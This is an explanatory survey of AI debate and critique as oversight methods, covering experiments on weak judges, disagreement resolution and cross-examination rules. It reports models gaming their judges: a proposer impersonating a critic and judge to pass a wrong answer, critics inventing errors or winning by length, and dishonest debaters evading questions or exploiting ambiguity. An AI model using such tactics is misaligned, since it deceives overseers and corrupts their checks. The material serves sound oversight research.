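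Completeness can depend on a rebuttal. If the judge cannot test a critique alone, an honest proposer needs a chance to reduce the dispute to something smaller that the judge can test. A rebuttal should therefore matter most when critics often make plausible false objections and the judge will check a short reply. It may also matter more in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

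Human judges may benefit more from a full exchange than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The study hid no evidence from the judges, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little above chance. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study had no version without rebuttals, so it does not show which round produced the improvement.

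Among the same study's model judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Other models showed no significant change. These results fit the idea that a judge needs some ability of its own to use a debate, although Carro and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Letting the models settle the disagreement

In all these debates, both sides hold their positions to the end. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop that rule. Their method, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps people reach agreement instead of ruling between them:

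1. Two models answer a question independently. The procedure goes ahead only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and says who has the better argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then restates its reasoning.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
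5. The judge reads their final positions. It can accept a shared answer or overrule it, and if the models still disagree, it chooses.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. GPQA and SuperGPQA cover graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from many fields. On each question, exactly one of the two models began with the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over judges and benchmarks.

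| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two models arguing independently | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. But for the first pair of models it did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments, and on average it did worse than always taking the stronger model's first answer. A developer might not know which model is stronger on a new kind of question, so Jiang and colleagues also tried a sample in which each model's first answer was right about half the time. The method beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations on this sample. It also scored above 50%, which is what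 following one model throughout would give, in every combination except three on Humanity's Last Exam.

The method saves the judge effort mainly because the judge hardly decides anything. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of their 607 shared answers. Deferring made sense, since the judge alone was right only about a fifth of the time, but it also meant that most of the method's errors occurred when both models agreed on a wrong answer and the judge approved it. GPT-4o changed its answers especially readily, switching from a correct answer to a wrong one in 36% of its turns. The method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

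Jiang and colleagues also prove that their method beats debate for a weak enough judge, provided that the models' confidence is well calibrated. They measure calibration with β, the mean squared difference between a model's confidence in the correct answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the model chooses that answer and 0 otherwise. The probability that both models end up with the correct answer is then at least 1 − 8β, which is a useful bound only if β is below 0.125. The four models' β values, averaged over all their turns, are between 0.24 and 0.27. This makes the bound negative, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

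Requiring consensus can also lower accuracy. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on a verdict after reading a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When agreement wasn't required, a copy that alone held the correct view abandoned it 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected it only 18% of the time. This pattern reversed with panels of different models. The experimenters had assigned the initial beliefs, so the rates may not carry over, but they suggest that two copies of one model would be a riskier choice for Disagreement Resolution than the mixed pairs in the experiments.

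Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that if a model is dishonest, their method, Disagreement Resolution, is about as vulnerable as debate. It may be more vulnerable, because the honest model may give in, and the judge then sees two models in agreement. Debate lets an honest opponent keep objecting until the judge decides, and its soundness depends on those objections. If both models are dishonest and favour the same false answer, they never disagree, so Disagreement Resolution does not begin.

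## What happens when proposer and critic are trained to win over the judge?

Training models to win debates changes how they argue, because each model learns to make whatever arguments win the judge's vote, whether or not they are true. Findings about models without this training may therefore not hold for trained ones. One such finding, from Elasky and colleagues, is that rebuttals add nothing measurable.

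In an early training experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael assigned each debater one of two possible answers to a reading-comprehension question (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The starting model, which had only learned to imitate examples, won 31% of its rounds against other versions of itself. After full training to win debates, it won 67%, and the judge became more accurate. Because the debaters never chose their own answers, the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's answers.

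### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge model with fixed weights keeps making the same kinds of mistake, so a proposer that finds one can keep exploiting it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in training prevents this.

Tricks of this kind also carry over easily to new problems. A phrase that impresses the judge may work on all of them, while a new piece of mathematics helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, a model rewarded for matching the true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap grew far less for a model rewarded by a judge. They conclude that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving mathematics.

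In one of their transcripts, a proposer trained without an opponent got a wrong answer past the judge. The problem was about a boss who puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and a secretary who always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 still in the pile and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives 704 in total. The proposer padded its solution with invented favourable comments from a critic and a judge, and the real judge accepted 128.

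This impersonation appeared in about 90% of the proposer's answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A critic earns its reward by exposing such errors. Here it could have pointed out that letter 9 might already be done, which the judge can confirm without solving the puzzle. The critic also trains alongside the proposer, so it can learn to deal with new tricks as they appear.

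### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and never updated it. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it. The design imitates a future in which an older model supervises the training of a more capable successor.

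They compared three formats:

1. **Answer only.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
2. **Answer and critique.** The critic comments on the solution before the judge decides.
3. **Answer, critique and rebuttal.** The proposer also replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge votes eight times on each answer. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the proposer gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching the true answers. That run gives a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve.

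A single model acts as both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and reasons in private before it writes. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn, continues each to a verdict, and updates the model on that turn alone. Each critique is therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution.

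After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues can therefore tolerate a critic that lies, as long as its pressure improves those first answers.

### What the critic changed

At its best point in training, the proposer solved 74.7% of the test problems with a critic and 72.6% without one. A proposer trained on the true answers solved 77.3%. The critic thus recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost to the judge's mistakes, or about 45%.

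These figures combine four runs with a critic and three without, and the upper limit comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training went on, but with one it levelled off after about 40% of the training and stayed there. Holding peak accuracy is more useful than raising the peak by two points, because a developer working on a task with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

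To see whether the judge was still doing its job, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.58. If it later accepts 74 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, the proposer's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.24. The answer-only runs showed this pattern of reward hacking, and their MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer.

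The transcripts suggest how the critic helped. In one, the proposer had to minimize an expression and assumed that a quantity could take its lowest conceivable value. The critic replied in under 100 words that this value was impossible, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge worked through the equation, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case. The judge checked the case and dismissed the objection.

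Proposers trained against a critic stopped impersonating the judge, though they still took unjustified shortcuts. The critic's usual prompt described it as an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted only to attack. It pointed out real gaps, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

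Other training changes helped less. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up reward hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline steeper. In preliminary runs, neither keeping the opponent fixed nor allowing draws worked better than having no critic.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debate.

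The weakened judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy both held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The proposer was nearly as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had brought no advantage because the judge was already holding up.

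The arguments were poor. Facing the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details when it saw both sides. In one debate, the critic questioned a piece of calculus without naming an error. The proposer restated the derivative and explained why it was right, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

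### Models told to give wrong answers

A developer might also worry about a model that starts out trying to deceive the judge. As a mild test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong final answer.

At first the proposer followed its prompt to give wrong answers, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual, but with training it peaked at a level similar to that of an ordinary proposer in the same format. Correct solutions won more often, so the proposer learned to ignore its prompt. This also happened without a critic, but the critic again protected against reward hacking later in training.

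In a further run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing it. Training corrected the proposer's deception but not the critic's, because the critic can earn its reward by lying about a correct solution.

This result is little evidence about how a model with a deceptive aim of its own would behave. Training easily removes an instruction given in a prompt, and the proposer earned more reward for honest work than for following the instruction.

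### The critic that won by writing more

All these results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and rebuttals. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must prepare for any attack. If the judge also mistakes length for substance, the critic can win whether the answer is right or wrong. The proposer then gets almost no reward in either case, so it has little incentive to be correct.

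Judges have a familiar weakness for long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but several newer ones penalized long answers, sometimes so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a longer correct one. A word limit that suits one judge may therefore be unnecessary or badly chosen for another.

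The word limit applies only to the reply the critic shows the judge, not to its private reasoning, and the critic loses reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Runs with the three limits had similar peaks. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

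Short critiques work well for errors that can be explained in a sentence or two, such as an impossible value or a skipped case. A flaw that takes a page of calculation to expose may not fit in 150 words, and the judge may then accept the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but their experiments do not measure it, because accuracy on competition problems does not show which valid objections the critic had to leave out.

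A separate experiment suggests that the critic's ability was not the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Better critics alone might therefore not close the remaining gap to the 77.3% limit.

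### When the critic hacks the judge and the proposer still improves

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment in which debate training raised the proposer's accuracy but made reward hacking worse. The experiment used the harder problems from a standard set of competition mathematics questions. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both proposer and critic, and the judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen3 model itself. The critic replied once in the shorter format, while the longer format also let the proposer answer the critique and the critic reply a second time.

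With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate proposers than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. In the longer format, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

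The proposer kept improving under such a judge because training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem and favors those that do better than the others. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions lose, but they still win more often than wrong ones, so training still favors correctness. This signal disappears only when the critic wins equally often against correct and wrong solutions.

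Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. The experimenters had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to give it room to improve. The Gemini model had harder problems and more room to improve at solving them.

The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation for the critic's dominance. The critic in the Qwen3 experiment could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic dominate when they set no limit. Having the last word can't be the whole cause, since the Gemini critic also had it in the two-turn format. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the Qwen3 results come from a single run of each format. Still, both teams saw a critic with room to write learn to exploit the judge,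 which suggests that debate training produces such critics unless the rules prevent it.

### Does the critic need to be trained at all?

A cheaper study suggests that optimizing the critic may be unnecessary. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

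Selection then takes the place of learning. To imitate a stronger critic, the method draws m critiques of a solution and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most. To imitate a stronger proposer, it draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest expected score against that critic. In a pool of N solutions ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the probability of selecting the one with rank i is

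(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. The method can adjust the pressure on each player separately, which is hard to do in real training.

Arcadia Alignment applied this to 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect and improved accuracy. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped with the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

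A follow-up analysis compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programs with a rebuttal round. Much of the gain may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's score. Simple voting similarly performed well against extra levels of critique.

One transcript also shows why a more persuasive critique is not always more accurate. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, it returned 6. The critique that Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong. The program was wrong, but the correct value is 5. One step reaches the first neighbour, and each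 two-step trip back through the centre then has an even chance of reaching the other, so the walk needs two such trips on average.

These results seem to conflict with the preliminary finding of Kenton and colleagues that an untrained opponent did no better than no opponent. A difference in optimisation pressure may explain this. Choosing among 50 solutions can only bring out behaviour that the model already shows, whereas reinforcement learning can discover a trick and spread it to every question, so a fixed critic may cope with selection but fail against reinforcement learning. The critics also differed, since Sonnet had its reasoning turned off and its prompt forbade it to concede. Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit from stronger critics, because its estimates became noisier as selection became stricter. The Gemini result is more direct evidence about full training, but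 Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their fixed-critic runs.

### Which part of debate's guarantee the runs test

These experiments test the claim behind debate that a proposer facing a motivated opponent does best by being correct. With short critiques, the claim held well enough to keep accuracy from falling. Without a word limit, completeness failed because a critic that wins on almost every problem also defeats honest proposers with correct answers. Soundness was imperfect throughout because the judge accepted some wrong answers after hearing the critic.

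These debates do not test whether debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. In theory, debate does this by splitting a disputed claim into subclaims until one is simple enough to check, but none of these debates did so. The judge read a complete solution and a few comments on it, and the Gemini judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone. The judge was also told to rule on the final answer, which is harder than finding a flaw because the answer can be right despite a mistake in the reasoning. A valid objection therefore sometimes left the judge to work out the answer itself.

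A proposer also had no chance to build an obfuscated argument, in which an error is hidden among many subclaims. Testing that requires training on a game that breaks arguments into subclaims. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to one such game, the prover-estimator game.

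## What does cross-examination add to a debate?

In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate, and can show the judge quotes from the copy's answers. The rule came from a team at OpenAI that tried, in the second half of 2019, to run debates that narrow a disagreement to one small claim. People played both the debaters and the judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what went wrong and the rules they wrote in response.

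One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. The judge knew much less physics than either of them. Both debaters propose an answer and criticize the other's, so "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" are clearer names here than "proposer" and "critic".

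### How dishonest debaters escaped

At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The judges were online crowd workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

Dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand ("What do you mean by the density varying?") and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which questions had been answered, and many debates turned into two people repeating their most persuasive points.

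Dishonest debaters also gained control of the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and filling in the parts with claims that were each true. The honest debater used its space to attack this framework instead of explaining the right one, and did worse than when the roles were reversed.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes imagines two physicists who each say that the other's argument contains a flaw. A judge who does not know the subject cannot tell which alleged flaw to pursue, however carefully they read. The debaters do know, so the rules should let them use that knowledge to direct the debate.

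### The rules

Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four subclaims. The position and its subclaims together may take up 250 characters.
2. Both then object, again at the same time, to particular subclaims of the other side or to the way its argument fits together. Objections also have a limit of 250 characters.
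3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument.
4. If a debater has challenged any objection, one disputed pair of claim and objection becomes the subject of the next round. A depth limit caps the number of rounds.
5. When the debate reaches the limit, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Whoever wins this last dispute wins the whole debate.

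Because both sides move at the same time, neither can set the framework first. Concessions and challenges make evasion harder because a debater has to take a position on each objection. The judge may consult earlier rounds to understand the terms but rules only on the last one.

The team told its judges that both debaters were trying to convince them and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and truthful. A judge who finds strong evidence that a debater has lied or misled should therefore rule against that debater, and can accept any claim both debaters agree on. Judging this way is much easier than weighing two whole arguments. If the debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection, the judge should assume each conceded objection would probably have succeeded and that no obvious objection is missing.

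In training, both models might lie, which would make the first assumption false. Barnes and colleagues reply that the assumption doesn't have to be true, because honesty is still the best strategy if judges who make the assumption prefer honest play to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But training may never reach that strategy. If both models start out dishonest, they need some reward for being less dishonest than each other, and these instructions may not provide it. One reader of the writeup suggested that they would, since the more blatant liar will usually be caught first, though this depends on judges not punishing slips that are irrelevant to the answer.

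Barnes and colleagues were also fairly sure that the advice about conceded objections was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to make even a weak objection if its chance of success is above 10%. How often objections are made or conceded is therefore weaker evidence of their merit than the judge is told to assume.

The rules did not settle who picks the disputed pair. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater pick it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* later describes choosing at random which debater decides. This allowed a dishonest debater to return to the same question whenever its turn came and keep the debate going indefinitely. Their remedy was to deduct points for each choice. Suppose each choice loses a debater one point and a win earns twenty. An honest debater that needs five choices to reach a flaw loses five points but recovers them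 by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without ever finding a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring for claims about probabilities. If something has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who looks at the outcome will prefer the overconfident answer 98 times in 100. They therefore score the stated probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy on average. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest 98% averages −0.10 and the 99.99% averages −0.18, because the overconfident debater gets a much lower score in the rare cases where the claim is false.

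### One phrase, two meanings

Splitting arguments into short pieces created a new problem, because nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and a piece of an argument loses the context that made its terms clear.

Suppose the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X is ambiguous. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y. On another, X implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest debater defends the first reading, and if the honest debater disputes the implication, the dishonest debater defends the second. This is the motte-and-bailey fallacy. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who writes ambiguously, because honest debaters have the same 250-character limit and will write ambiguously too.

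Barnes first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they might need. Barnes told Filan that this was hopeless because an opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that did not have the later knowledge.

A debater may cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument. It picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and writes a question, which is answered by a copy of the opponent exactly as it was just after writing that statement. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. A statement therefore means whatever its author would have said it meant at the time.

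The copy of the dishonest debater does not know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't interpret an ambiguous claim in whichever way best avoids the attack. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that is false under that interpretation. If they vary, the honest debater shows the judge two contradictory answers. Most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time, since the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

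### Counting primes and floating icebergs

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). To defend the false total, the dishonest debater has to overcount the primes in some part of the range, and claims that there are five up to 10. The honest debater disputes this, since there are only four.

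In the next round, the dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the total includes 5 twice and so is not the number of primes up to 10. If "between" leaves out 5, the two counts can be added, but the second is false.

Before making its objections, the honest debater therefore asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the second count and quotes this answer. The judge only has to check the numbers 6 to 10 to see that 7 is the only prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

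The team found harder cases in physics. One dishonest debater argued that a full tub overflows when air escapes from an iceberg floating in it, because "the iceberg" then sinks deeper and displaces more water. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water spills only if the *total* displacement increases. If the phrase includes the air, the first step fails, because the air escapes instead of sinking. In cross-examination, a copy of the dishonest debater has to choose one meaning, and the honest debater can use its answer to decide which step to attack. Without cross-examination, an honest debater had to convince the judge that its opponent had used the phrase in two different ways, which did not work reliably.

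### Why the theoretical reach grows from PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer can work out who should win by trying every possible continuation, one after another. It needs only enough memory for one transcript at a time, and a transcript can't be longer than the judge can read.

NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the question. The solution may also be exponentially long. For example, a short program might determine which points are linked in a network of 2ⁿ points. The problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A solution would list a colour for every point, and with n = 100 nobody could write it down. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists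 believe it is larger.

To explain why cross-examination helps, Barnes and colleagues describe a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose state at any moment is too large to fit in the transcript. The dishonest debater gives a wrong final state and supports it by describing the state halfway through. The honest debater then has to say which half contains an error. If the judge could read whole states, this would work like the eight-number debate, and n halvings would lead to a single wrong step. But the dishonest debater can give only a short description, and many different states fit it.

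The honest debater needs only one question at the first split. The true start leads to exactly one halfway state, which differs in at least one bit from the state that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks for that bit and disputes whichever half the answer makes false.

After the next split, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch may be vague as well. Huge numbers of middle states could fit each end's description, even if none fits both. The honest debater can't rule them all out with a manageable number of questions. One reader described a guessing game with the same difficulty. A player is supposed to keep one word in mind but, whenever the guesses get close, switches to another word that fits the answers so far.

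A copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate can't adapt its answers to later moves, because it has no access to them. The honest debater can ask this copy for any bit of the state at any step. The copy's most common answers define a complete state for every step, as if the dishonest debater had written them all down in advance. The honest debater can then find an error by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. If the committed state at the midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error; otherwise the second half does.

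After n halvings, the two sides disagree about one step of the computation, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater's account of those bits matches the copy's answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the copy for that bit and shows the contradiction. Each try produces the copy's usual answer with a probability above one half, so the chance that ten tries all fail is less than one in a thousand.

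The same questions can test a solution that nobody could write down. In the colouring problem, the critic asks one copy of the proposer for the colour of one point and another copy for the colour of a point linked to it. An ordinary debater would see which link was in dispute and name two different colours. Separate copies can't coordinate their answers, so if no valid colouring exists, some pair of questions will reveal this.

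Brown-Cohen and colleagues later formalized the idea. In their definition, both debaters and the judge can question independent copies, and the judge does not have to read the whole transcript. The definition covers the simpler game, also called cross-examination, in which the judge checks only one disputed step of a written-out computation.

The NEXP result has the same weakness as the 2018 theorem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes told Filan that the result concerns problems whose answers both debaters know, and that real models clearly can't solve everything in NEXP. Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to an argument, but the honest debater still has to find the error in it, which may be impossible if the argument is very long.

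A reader of the later update suggested a simpler way to get the commitment, in which each debater writes out its full argument at the start and the other may quote from it. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Arguments in real debates might often be that short, and writing them out then gives most of the benefit without any copies of the debaters.

### Copies that must agree but stay unpredictable

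Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A dishonest debater wants its copies to give the same answers so that it never contradicts itself, but it also wants the honest debater to be unable to predict those answers.

Training debaters with cross-examination could resemble a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members choose different moves. A team that settles on rock will lose, because its opponents think the same way and can predict the move. If its members choose at random instead, their moves will differ two times out of three. In training, the models could keep switching strategies without ever settling on honesty. Nobody has shown whether this would happen with real models, which cannot predict each other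 perfectly.

The argument also needs the honest debater to know what its opponent's copies will say. One reader objected that two copies of a model do not automatically know each other's thoughts, because each may spend its effort on its own side of the case. The respondent suggested that the debaters could share internal activity as well as weights, as if one model were consulted twice, but was fairly unsure about such details. For a question like the one about "between 5 and 10", the honest debater can simply ask before it chooses what to attack. It needs to predict answers only when there are too many possible questions to ask.

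Letting the questioner choose which answer to show can hurt honest debaters. If an honest model misspeaks on 5% of tries, ten tries will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and a dishonest opponent can show the judge only that one. The judge has instructions to punish apparent lies, so the honest debater could lose despite having the correct answer. Showing the judge all ten answers, or only the most common one, would reduce this risk. However, the first option gives the judge more to read, and the second makes occasional contradictions harder to expose.

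Barnes and colleagues also expected that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to force a draw. For instance, a debater could answer every question by saying it is badly framed. If that debater later relies on a claim it refused to affirm, the honest debater can quote the refusal, so a debater who only evades has few claims left to use. Some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work, and the team did not resolve this. A method that mostly produces draws is useless for training, even if dishonest answers rarely win.

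### Standing in for copies of people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human experiments needed substitutes for questioning a saved copy of a debater. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent commits to that answer, and they replay the debate from there. This gives the right incentives only if both play in good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep going back forever.

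The other version uses teams of two. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried it when they described it. Each main debater's partner leaves the room during the argument. If one debater suspects that the other has changed what an earlier statement meant to help its case, the suspect's partner returns, reads the debate only up to that statement, and answers the same question the suspect answered. The accuser's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the suspect's partner. If the guess is correct, the accuser's team wins the debate outright.

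Readers quickly found ways to abuse accusations. A blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should accuse the other team as soon as its own chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. The accuser's partner also learns everything that has happened so far, which could help the team later. If each debate allows only one accusation, a dishonest team can make it early to prevent the honest team from making one.

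One reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with the accuser winning if the two partners disagree. The same reader noticed that a dishonest accuser could then ask a question so obscure that two honest partners would give different answers by chance. Another reader pointed out that the partners could agree to answer yes to everything. The first reader replied that the questioner could word the question so that a yes helped its own case.

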